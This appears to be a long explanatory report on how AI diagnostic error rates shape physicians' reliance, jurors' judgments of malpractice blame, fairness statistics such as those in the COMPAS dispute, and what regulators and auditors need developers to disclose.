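Chatbots can also give persuasive reasons for a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the model's answer 34% of the time if it had no citation and 77% of the time if it had one. But when the physician was right and the model was wrong, a citation reduced the share who kept their own answer from 92% to 35%. The citations seem to have made physicians more willing to accept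 advice, but no better at telling good advice from bad.

Simply asking doctors to judge whether the AI is right may not help. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ten physicians who made this judgment were right 61.5% of the time, and their diagnoses were no more accurate than those of ten physicians who did not make it.

Reminding doctors of their responsibility whenever they disagree with the AI looks more promising. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave 96 physicians ten written cases with advice from GPT-5.2. Physicians who saw this reminder made the right final diagnosis 71.7% of the time, compared with 59.2% in the control group. Each group had only 24 physicians, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The reminder also cannot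 help when the doctor and the AI overlook the same tumour, because it appears only when they disagree.

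## How error rates change judgments of blame

When a patient sues a doctor over a missed diagnosis, jurors must decide whether the doctor took reasonable care. If the doctor used an AI, its error rate can affect their decision by making the doctor's choice to trust or overrule the AI seem more or less sensible.

### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

The main experiment on this question was published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. A team at Brown University, including Michael Bernstein, who also led the mammography simulation, asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors. About half read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The others read about one who missed lung cancer in a patient who later died. Xi and Shroff (2025) report in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* that each participant answered one question: "Did the radiologist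 meet their duty of care to the patient?"

Each participant read one of five versions of the case. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who answered "no", and so sided against the radiologist:

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and its false omission rate is 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
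| The AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI caught it, and its false discovery rate is 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the bleed case, the share of people who blamed the radiologist rose by about 17 percentage points when an AI system caught the bleed the radiologist missed, an effect the Brown team calls an "AI penalty". The penalty disappeared when people were also told the AI's false discovery rate. In that group, 48.8% blamed the radiologist, which is not significantly different from the 56.3% who blamed a radiologist working without AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, its mistake alone did not significantly change the share who blamed the radiologist, but telling people its false omission rate lowered that share from 50% to 34%.

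In the cancer case, the error rates lowered blame by only six or seven points. With about 136 people in each group, drops of that size could easily be due to chance. The team suggests that participants may have thought the two illnesses and their outcomes differed in seriousness. A rough calculation from the group sizes supports a real difference between the cases for the false discovery rate (a drop of 24 points in the other case against six in the cancer case) but not for the false omission rate (16 against seven).

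Participants also read far less than a real jury would hear, as Xi and Shroff point out, and each gave a verdict alone.

### An alarm that is right half the time

Bernstein's explanation in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* is that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect". Someone who believes this will think that a radiologist who dismisses an alarm has ignored a near-certainty. The false discovery rate corrects that belief. If half of the alarms are false, a careful radiologist has to overrule about half of them, so disagreeing with the AI does not in itself suggest carelessness.

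A 50% false discovery rate means that a flagged patient has an even chance of a bleed, before considering the radiologist's own reading. Suppose a careful radiologist misses 10% of bleeds and correctly clears 95% of scans without one. Of 1,000 flagged scans, 500 show a bleed. The radiologist wrongly clears 50 of those and correctly clears 475 of the other 500. A bleed is therefore present in 50 of the 525 flagged scans the radiologist cleared, or about 10%.

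This calculation assumes that the radiologist and the AI make mistakes independently, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Still, the patient in this case received a drug that dissolves clots. A one-in-ten chance of a bleed is high before such treatment and would seem to justify a second look or a colleague's opinion.

The participants were therefore right to blame the radiologist less for dismissing a doubtful alarm than for dismissing an apparently certain one. But on average they seem to have treated the doubtful alarm as if there had been no alarm at all, which is harder to defend. The results make a remaining penalty of more than about five points unlikely. A juror could argue that a radiologist's duty is to read the scan competently, whatever the software shows, but then the alarm should not have counted against the radiologist in the group that saw no error rate either.

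### An all-clear that is wrong 1% of the time

The belief that AI is magic explains the other result less well. A false omission rate of 1% makes the AI look almost perfect, yet it also reduced blame. The Brown team suggests that any reminder of the AI's imperfection makes people more forgiving of human error. Alternatively, participants may have thought a bleed must have been very hard to see if such a reliable system had missed it.

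An experiment could separate these explanations by telling some participants that the false omission rate is 10%. If reminders of imperfection make people more forgiving, these participants should be at least as forgiving. If participants are judging how hard the bleed was to see, they should be less forgiving, because a miss by a worse system is less surprising.

Judging the difficulty in this way requires knowing what share of bleeds the AI misses, which depends on the base rate. Suppose one system had both of the error rates in the experiment, 1% and 50%. It would miss these shares of all bleeds:

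| Patients with a bleed | Bleeds that the AI misses |
|---|---|
| 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 49% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 20% | 3% |

In the top row, the system never flags anything, so a jury can learn nothing about this scan from the system's failure to flag it. In the bottom row, the AI catches 97% of bleeds, so a miss suggests that this bleed was unusual. Probably far more than 1% of emergency patients with stroke symptoms have bleeds, so the participants' leniency may have been fair, though they could not have known that from the 1% alone.

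The term "false omission rate" is also easy to misunderstand. Brown University's article describes it as "the proportion of AI results that AI incorrectly flagged as negative", which readers could take to mean a share of all results rather than a share of the negative results. A lawyer would explain the figure more clearly by telling jurors that one in 100 patients the AI clears has a bleed.

The experiment's figures are also less extreme than some that juries may hear. Bernstein and colleagues' mammography simulation produced false discovery rates of about 98% and false omission rates well below 1%. Nobody has tested how jurors react to numbers like these. A jury might well excuse any radiologist who ignored an alarm that is wrong 98% of the time, even though such an alarm still means a woman's risk is about three times the average.

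### What each lawyer would disclose

Both of the error rates in the experiment helped the radiologist, so a defence lawyer would want the jury to hear them. The patient's lawyer would prefer no figure, or a different one. For the hospital's tumour system, each side could choose from true statements:

| What happened | Radiologist's lawyer | Patient's lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI flagged the scan and the radiologist cleared it | "91% of this system's alarms are false." | "The alarm made a tumour nine times as likely." |
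| The AI and the radiologist both cleared the scan | "99.9% of its all-clears are right." | "It misses one tumour in ten, so the radiologist had to look carefully." |

The patient's lawyer could also truthfully tell the jury that the system raises no alarm for 91% of healthy patients. Many jurors would probably misread this as a 91% chance that the flagged patient had a tumour.

Each side can also answer the other's figure. A high false discovery rate is a poor excuse for ignoring alarms if the developer deliberately set a low threshold. The system's score for this scan is better evidence than an average for all alarms. A score of 50% would help the patient, and a score of 4% would help the radiologist. If the radiologist had never seen the false discovery rate, they cannot have dismissed the alarm because of it, though the rate may still help jurors judge whether the dismissal was sensible.

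The Brown experiment tested only figures that favour the defence and gave participants only one at a time. Real jurors would usually hear expert witnesses for both sides, so the 24-point drop probably overstates the effect of a false discovery rate at trial. The rate could still matter before trial, because most malpractice cases settle and the terms depend partly on what each side expects a jury to decide.

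US evidence rules are unlikely to settle which figure a jury hears. A proposed federal rule, Rule 707, would apply when a party offers machine output without an expert witness. According to LexBlog's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026), the output would have to meet the existing Rule 702 standards for expert testimony. It would have to help the jury, rest on sufficient data, and come from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. The drafting committee's example was an AI report concluding that a physician had missed a diagnosis.

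These standards draw on the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, which lists a method's known or potential error rate as something a judge should consider. But neither rule specifies which error rate. Unless the other side objected, a party could satisfy a judge by reporting a low false omission rate for a system that misses half of all bleeds.

The committee also decided in May 2026, after a public comment period, not to advance the proposal. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported plans for a small fall conference on the draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

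The delay may matter little for cases like the missed bleed. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that existing rules already require experts to show that the AI tools they rely on are reliable. He sees a gap in the rules for non-experts, such as a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. Malpractice trials normally involve medical experts, so those experts and the lawyers who hire them will usually choose which error rate to present.

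### Knowing how the case ended

Jurors also have trouble setting aside what happened to the patient, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. In a 1988 study by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, people thought a surgeon's decision to operate was better when the operation succeeded, although the surgeon could not have known the result.

Anderson, Leventhal and colleagues (2019), in *Belief bias and representation in assessing the Bayesian rationality of others*, tested whether people who judge a doctor give credit for using the base rate. They asked 98 students to assess an imaginary doctor who diagnosed pregnant women as carrying one fetus or twins. At least 90% of the women were carrying one, and the doctor's test was right only 70% or 75% of the time. "One fetus" was therefore the better diagnosis even when the test indicated twins. The students also learned whether each diagnosis had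 turned out to be correct. The paper's averages imply that they called the diagnosis reasonable about this often:

| The doctor's diagnosis | Turned out right | Turned out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the base rate | 67% | 54% |
| Ignored the base rate | 59% | 39% |

The students gave doctors some credit for good reasoning but more for being right. They considered a doctor who ignored the base rate and happened to be right at least as reasonable as one who used it and happened to be wrong.

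In a second experiment, 141 people recruited online saw the same kind of information as percentages, as counts, or as a bar divided into sections whose widths matched the counts. People who saw the bar were best at distinguishing good reasoning from bad. The paper reports no such advantage for counts written as numbers, even though counts help people solve the mammography problem themselves. The outcome appears to have influenced people whichever format they saw. Only 75 of the 141 passed all four attention checks, so the comparison of formats needs repeating, preferably with jurors who have a reason to concentrate. A lawyer could still reasonably show a jury a bar that represents all the AI's alarms, with the false ones shaded.

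All the participants in the bleed case knew that the patient was harmed, so outcome bias cannot explain why different error rates produced different verdicts. It may help explain why 56% sided against a radiologist who had used no AI. Outcome bias is also the best argument for telling jurors the false discovery rate, because they know that this alarm was right, and seeing the rate helps them remember that the radiologist didn't know this.

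### Reading the scan twice

The Brown team's next experiment used the same bleed case but varied how the radiologist read the scan. According to the abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged the scan but the radiologist had seen no bleeding. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with the AI's result.

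Among participants who learned of a single reading, 74.7% sided against the radiologist, compared with 52.9% of those who learned of two. This 22-point drop is almost as large as the one from disclosing a 50% false discovery rate, even though it required no statistics, so disclosing error rates is only one way to reduce the AI penalty.

Participants may have taken the second reading as a sign of extra care, or valued an opinion the radiologist formed before seeing the AI's. The experiment changed both together, so it cannot show which mattered. It also does not show that two readings make patients safer, because the radiologist missed the same bleed in both versions. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality too.

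Reading every scan twice also takes time. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that each practice will have to weigh that time against the lower legal risk. His colleague Grayson Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that if nothing changes and overruling the AI is legally dangerous, radiologists have a reason to go along with doubtful alarms, and patients then undergo needless tests.

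### Following or rejecting advice without an error rate

In many cases jurors may hear no error rate, but an earlier experiment suggests that they will still give the AI's advice considerable weight. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 US adults to judge a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants knew that the system had regulatory approval but not how often it was wrong.

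Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants. German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the judge appoints, so the researchers included physicians as well as the public. Participants rated how reasonable the physician's decision was, from 1 to 7:

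| Who judged | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted nonstandard advice | Rejected nonstandard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

In every group, the physician who rejected advice to give the standard dose got the lowest rating, as expected, because this physician departed from both normal practice and the AI's advice. In 2020, US adults thought it slightly more reasonable to follow the AI's advice to give five times the standard dose than to reject it and give the standard dose. By 2023 that difference was no longer significant.

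Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the overall pattern held up. But the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71 among US adults. Attitudes to AI may have changed in those three years, or changes in the wording and the sample may explain the difference. Either way, the early figures are probably a poor guide to how much weight a jury would give AI advice today.

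About a third of the people who completed the 2020 experiment failed its comprehension checks, and Tobia and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis. The experiment's scenario, with two doses and one decision, is much simpler than a false omission rate, so a lawyer who introduces an error rate should expect some jurors to misremember or ignore it.

Patients react in a similar way even before anything has gone wrong. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025) asked 1,606 US adults to imagine receiving the results of a lung scan. In one version, an AI system put their risk of cancer at 5–15% and recommended an immediate follow-up scan, while the radiologist put it at 1–2% and recommended waiting six months. In this version, 48% of participants chose to follow the radiologist's advice, compared with 63% when the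 radiologist gave the same advice without AI. Participants also rated the radiologist lower when the AI disagreed.

Participants did not similarly penalise a radiologist who recommended more testing than the AI. Since they did not know whether anyone had cancer, outcome bias cannot explain this. Many people may prefer the more cautious advice, whoever gives it. Patients' and jurors' reactions both give a radiologist reason to order the extra test.

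### Sharing responsibility with an AI system

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people held a worker more responsible for a shared mistake when the worker's partner was an AI rather than a human. In four experiments with about 1,800 people in total, participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. The pair made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and nothing indicated which of them had caused it. Participants rated the employee's responsibility between 7 and 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when the partner was an AI.

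This happened even when participants imagined that they were the employee, although people usually avoid blaming themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that AI is less free than a person to choose its actions. They did not register their hypotheses in advance, but the result appeared in all four experiments.

In the bleed case, by contrast, an AI system that made the same mistake did not significantly change how many people blamed the radiologist. But Nyilasy and colleagues compared having an AI partner with having a human one who could take half the blame, while the Brown team compared it with having no partner. Adding an AI to a decision may do little to spread responsibility. Neither experiment establishes whether disclosing a high error rate would move blame from the employee or radiologist to the AI's developer.

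That question becomes pressing when the AI acts first and a clinician reviews only some of its decisions, as in a Utah pilot where an AI system renews prescriptions. For *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), LaRocco, Tan and colleagues surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs, mostly from a single university hospital system. They asked about a safeguard they called calibrated escalation, in which the AI stops and sends a case to a clinician whenever its confidence falls below a threshold.

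Of those who answered, 67.4% said they would not permit AI to prescribe without this safeguard, though they would not necessarily permit it with the safeguard. Without a clinician's sign-off, no more than about 5% supported AI issuing any kind of new prescription. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for renewing low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions.

The clinicians also cared whether the AI's confidence was calibrated. On a five-point scale where 3 meant "as safe as an AI that never escalates", they rated a calibrated system 3.71 and an uncalibrated one 2.06. It is surprising that they rated the uncalibrated system below 3, since an AI that sends the wrong cases for review still sends some. Perhaps they feared that such a system would make everyone less careful about the cases it did not send.

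LaRocco and colleagues then described a patient who had a serious reaction to a drug that the AI had prescribed, and asked how responsible each party was on a scale from 0 to 5. There were four versions:

| Version | AI's confidence | Clinician saw the confidence | Clinician reviewed and agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | No | No |
| 2 | High | No | No |
| 3 | Low | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | High | Yes | Yes |

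In all four cases, respondents assigned more responsibility on average to organisations (the AI company, the regulator and the health system) than to the clinician and the patient. The gap was narrowest when the AI reported low confidence and the clinician agreed with it anyway. The paper concludes that clinicians accept liability only when they can see the AI's reasoning and confidence.

The survey cannot support such a strong conclusion, because the clinician saw the AI's confidence only in the versions where the clinician also reviewed and approved the prescription. People would probably hold a clinician who approved a prescription more responsible for it, whether or not the AI displayed a confidence score. A fairer test would include a clinician who approves the prescription without seeing a score.

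Versions 3 and 4 allow one clean comparison because they differ only in the AI's confidence. Respondents gave the clinician 0.16 points more responsibility when the AI had low confidence. That makes sense, because a clinician who approves a doubtful recommendation has been warned. But the difference is very small on a five-point scale, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. When the AI acted without review, respondents gave the AI company 0.29 points more responsibility if the AI had been highly confident. They may have seen the confidence as a fault in the product.

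The reason for low confidence may also matter. When confidence was low because several drugs were defensible, 71% of respondents wanted to see the options with a confidence score for each. When it was low because the AI had seen few similar patients in training, only 37% wanted the options, and 47% wanted the patient's clinical data with no recommendation. LaRocco and colleagues argue that the clinician should bear more of the responsibility in the first situation and the developer in the second. This seems fair, provided the AI can distinguish the two situations.

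Respondents disagreed about who should set the threshold for escalation. Only 5.3% chose the AI company, while 59.5% chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body representing several groups. The threshold affects blame as well as safety, because a lower one leaves more of the AI's doubtful prescriptions without a clinician's review.

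## What regulators, auditors and hospitals need to see

In the survey on AI prescribing, most clinicians wanted a regulator or an independent board, rather than the AI company, to set the threshold for escalation. Whoever sets it needs to know how many cases the system misses and how many false alarms it raises at each threshold, and no single rate shows both. An overseer therefore needs the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives at each threshold. It also needs a description of the people tested and the dates of the test and the follow-up.

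### How a headline rate depends on the mix of cases

AI companies now measure how well their own agents, systems that carry out tasks such as writing and running code, can do AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

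| Tasks | Period | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | March | 23% |
| Would take a person two to four hours | October | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | March | 13% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

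News outlets chose different rows for their headlines. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) led with the 46%, while Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) led with the monitoring figure.

A manager deciding whether an agent can watch a training run overnight needs the 79% figure, and one who wants serving code needs the 25% figure. The 46% figure would mislead both. It covers tasks of a certain length in a different period, so it isn't an average of the other two.

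A rate like this can also rise when the agents have not improved. Suppose researchers give agents only monitoring tasks, where they succeed 79% of the time, and serving tasks, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from 20% to 70% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 63%, even though the agents are no better at either kind. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so some of the rise from 23% to 46% could come from people learning what agents are good at. With counts for each kind of task in both months, an overseer could apply October's success rates to March's mix of tasks and see how much of the rise remained.

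A developer should also report how many results were unclear, because the success rate depends on how they are counted. The Rundown AI notes that the success charts in an earlier OpenAI report left out uncertain outcomes. If agents succeed at 40 tasks, fail at 40 and have unclear results on 20, the success rate is 50% without the unclear tasks, 40% if they all count as failures and 60% if they all count as successes.

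### Two groups with different base rates

An overseer also has to check whether a system works equally well for different groups of people, and here the usual statistics can conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, links them with one formula:

false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the system flags, which equals one minus specificity. The miss rate is the share of truly positive cases that it fails to flag, which equals one minus sensitivity.

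Suppose a system has a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 30% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people are positive, and the system flags 350 of them. Since those 350 are 60% of all its flags, it must also flag about 233 of the 500 negative people, or 47%. In the second group, 300 people are positive. The system flags 210 of them and 140 of the 700 negative people, or 20%.

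A developer could try to bring the first group's false positive rate down to 20% as well, but then either its precision or its miss rate would have to differ from the second group's:

| Group | Base rate | Precision | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second group | 30% | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| First group, same precision and miss rate | 50% | 60% | 30% | 47% |
| First group, same precision and false positive rate | 50% | 60% | 70% | 20% |
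| First group, same miss rate and false positive rate | 50% | 78% | 30% | 20% |

No useful system can match all three while the base rates differ, unless it never raises a false alarm. A better model can narrow the gaps, but an overseer who demands equality on every measure is asking for something impossible.

Base rates in medicine often differ between groups. Suppose the hospital's tumour system has the same sensitivity and specificity for older and younger patients, but 2% of the older patients have a tumour and only 0.5% of the younger ones do. Its precision will be 17% for the older patients and 5% for the younger ones. An auditor who compared only precision might wrongly conclude that the system was worse at reading younger patients' scans.

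### The COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, software from a company then called Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the method behind a 2016 news investigation, compares scores from Broward County in Florida with arrests over the next two years. It treats a medium or high score as a flag. The counts are below, with the rates that follow from them:

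| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged and not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Unflagged and rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Unflagged and not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| False omission rate | 35% | 29% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded from the last two rows that the software's errors fell unfairly on black defendants. Northpointe replied that the software was unbiased because its predictions were about equally reliable for both groups, as the row for precision shows.

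Northpointe's choice makes sense for a judge, who sees a score and has to decide what it means. If a flag had been right 63% of the time for black defendants and 40% of the time for white ones, a judge who treated all flags alike would have been too harsh on white defendants. But a defendant who won't reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly flagged, which was 45% for black defendants and 23% for white ones. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom ProPublica quotes in its reply to the company, said that such a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

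Different base rates explain much of the gap. If COMPAS had had the same precision and miss rate for white defendants as for black defendants, their false positive rate would have been 27% by the formula, still far below the 45% for black defendants. Northpointe was right that a gap of this kind can arise without any flaw in the scoring. But it went too far in saying that the inaccurate predictions were of "no practical use" to people working in criminal justice, because a county deciding whether to buy the software has to consider whom its mistakes will harm.

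Chouldechova shows how to calculate the harm from unequal false positive rates under a simple policy. If a flag adds 30 days in jail, then among people who would not have been rearrested, black defendants would spend about six more days in jail on average than white defendants. That figure is 30 days multiplied by the difference between the two groups' false positive rates.

When a flag brings help instead of punishment, it may be fairer to compare groups by their miss rates. If the county had used COMPAS to offer places on a drug treatment programme, 48% of the white defendants who were later rearrested would have received no offer, compared with 28% of the black defendants who were later rearrested. An overseer therefore has to find out what happens to flagged people before deciding which gap matters more.

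Published counts also let readers catch mistakes. In its reply, ProPublica wrote that 45% of black defendants rated higher-risk were misclassified, compared with 23% of white defendants with comparable scores. Those figures are actually the percentages of defendants who were rated higher-risk among those who were not rearrested. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants were not rearrested, so the misclassified share was higher for white defendants. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* correctly states that the company was using predictive values while the journalists had reported true and false positive rates.

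### Dates, definitions and small groups

There was also a mistake in the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the journalists had applied their cutoff date to only some defendants. Their records ended around 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. The journalists dropped these people if they had not been rearrested but kept 998 who had been. This raised the two-year base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

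The false positive rate stayed the same, because it depends only on people who were not rearrested, and the miss rate hardly changed. Precision changed much more. If the miss rate had stayed constant, Bayes' theorem implies that correcting the base rate would lower precision for all defendants from 61% to about 52%. An overseer who received only the 61% figure could not have discovered the error. Barenstein found it by plotting the dates on which defendants received their scores.

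The definition of a positive case matters just as much. COMPAS is supposed to predict new offences, but the data records new arrests. If the police were quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, the recorded base rate for black defendants would be too high, and some flags counted as correct would reflect policing rather than crime.

Splitting results by group also leaves fewer cases in each. Suppose ten of the hospital's 100 tumours were in patients under 40, and the system found nine. Its sensitivity in that group would be 90%, the same as overall, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. A developer who reports "90% in all age groups" without the counts would claim far more than the test supports. For small groups, the overseer may have to combine results from several hospitals.

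### Checking a sample of all-clears

To estimate the false omission rate, an auditor needs to re-examine cases that the system cleared. Suppose that a definitive test exists, which avoids the follow-up problem for the moment. If the true false omission rate is r, the chance of finding no misses in n randomly chosen all-clears is

(1 − r)^n

This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so the rough rule of dividing three by the number of cases gives a 95% upper limit. For the hospital's 9,019 all-clears, and assuming that the system's alarms include 90 tumours, that means:

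| All-clears checked, no misses found | Upper limit for false omission rate | Tumours the system could have missed | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 90 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 27 | 77% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 91% |

Finding no errors in 300 cases is consistent with an error rate of up to about 1%, which is also the base rate in the screening programme. On this evidence, an all-clear from the system may be no more informative than one from a program that never flags anything.

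Even 3,000 cases may be too few to show that a good system meets the limit. If its true false omission rate were 0.05%, half the limit, the auditor would still have a 78% chance of finding at least one miss. The auditor would need about 4,700 cases to show that the rate is below 0.1% despite one miss, and about 6,300 despite two. The auditor should fix the sample size and the number of permitted misses beforehand, so that a developer can't keep asking for new samples until one passes.

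Scores can make an audit more efficient. Suppose eight of the ten missed tumours are among the 1,000 unflagged scans with the highest scores. An auditor who checked those scans would find eight missed tumours, compared with about one from checking 1,000 unflagged scans at random. The auditor still needs a random sample of the low-scoring scans, which may include tumours that the system cannot recognise. To estimate the overall rate, the auditor must weight each group's result by the total number of scans in that group.

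### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah shows how an overseer can relax its checks in stages. An AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the system's decisions after it makes them, and from then on a physician checks a weekly sample.

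If the first 100 reviews found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 clean reviews, the limit would be 0.6%. That is probably good enough for letting an AI system prescribe acne creams, but it would be a weak basis for letting it start patients on blood thinners. Reviewing 20 cases a week would add about 1,000 more in a year, but pooling them would make sense only if the software and the kind of patient had stayed the same.

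The reliability of such a scheme depends on more than the number of reviews. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may go along with it, as the mammography readers sometimes did with wrong all-clears. A stricter test would have the physician, in some cases, choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. The sample should also include patients the system turned away, because reviewing only prescriptions would miss people who needed one and didn't get it.

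### What approved products disclose

Manufacturers often publish much less than an overseer would need. Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, examined the package inserts of 20 AI products for radiology that Japan's medical device regulator had approved by the end of 2024. Most inserts gave sensitivity, but only two gave precision and only one gave a negative predictive value. Here are some of the results from tests of the software on its own:

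| Product | Reported results |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 scan software, "mid" or higher scores flagged | Sensitivity 85.0%, specificity 45.7% |
| The same software, only "high" scores flagged | Sensitivity 55.0%, specificity 81.5% |
| First breast ultrasound product | Sensitivity 100% and specificity 2.2% per case |
| Second breast ultrasound product, 50 images | Accuracy 80%, sensitivity 100%, specificity 73% |
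| Chest X-ray software | Sensitivity 64.3% and precision 56.7% per finding; specificity 90.6% and negative predictive value 90.9% per case |

Both ultrasound products have a sensitivity of 100%, but the first also flagged nearly every case without a lesion. The second product's figures imply that only about 13 of the 50 images were positive. Finding all of them is encouraging, but the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 79%.

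The chest X-ray software has the widest range of statistics, but they don't fit in a single table of outcomes because two are based on findings and two on cases. Its negative predictive value is the easiest to judge because the insert also gives the base rate. About 25% of the test cases had findings, and an all-clear lowered the chance of a finding to 9%.

Different thresholds make comparisons even harder. The lowest sensitivity of any product is 67.7% in the review's abstract and 55.0% in its main text, but its table includes a pneumonia product with 53.8% at its stricter threshold. A hospital comparing two brochures is unlikely to do better, since the reviewers read every insert and still reported more than one answer.

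None of the inserts gave results by age, sex or ethnicity, though three gave them by make of scanner. One product that detects lung nodules found 69% of them on both Siemens and Canon scanners, but it raised 2.9 false alarms per patient on the Siemens scanners and 1.3 on the Canon ones. A hospital with Siemens scanners could therefore expect more than twice as many false alarms.

Kikuchi and colleagues looked only at package inserts, so fuller results may exist in research papers or in the regulator's files. But the insert is the document a clinician is most likely to have. The problem also exists outside Japan. The review cites a study of 691 AI devices cleared in the US, which found that 95.5% of the regulatory summaries lacked demographic data.

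### What the rules require

Current law rarely requires a developer to publish the full table. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their lifetime, and requires providers to state in the instructions what that level is and which metrics they used. Article 13 leaves the choice of metric to the provider and requires performance on specific groups of people only "when appropriate". A provider could satisfy the wording by reporting sensitivity and specificity at one threshold, without any counts.

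These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Until then, a hospital that wants the figures has to ask for them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software that analyses scans. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that developers report subgroup results and confidence intervals. It also includes an example of a model card, a short standard summary of a system. This comes closer to what an overseer needs, but FDA guidance does not bind developers.

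Under the FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support, software falls outside the agency's device rules only if it lets a clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images remains under those rules, so the hospital's tumour system would still need FDA review. A tool that suggests treatments from a patient's written records might not need it, and the hospital could then be the first outsider to ask for its error rates.

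From January 2025, a separate US rule required certified electronic health record systems to give users information about the predictive tools supplied with them, including how the developer had tested their validity and fairness. The rule listed the topics to cover but let developers choose the statistics. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these requirements. A hospital would therefore be safer writing the disclosures it wants into its purchase contracts, where it can also specify the counts, the threshold and the subgroups.

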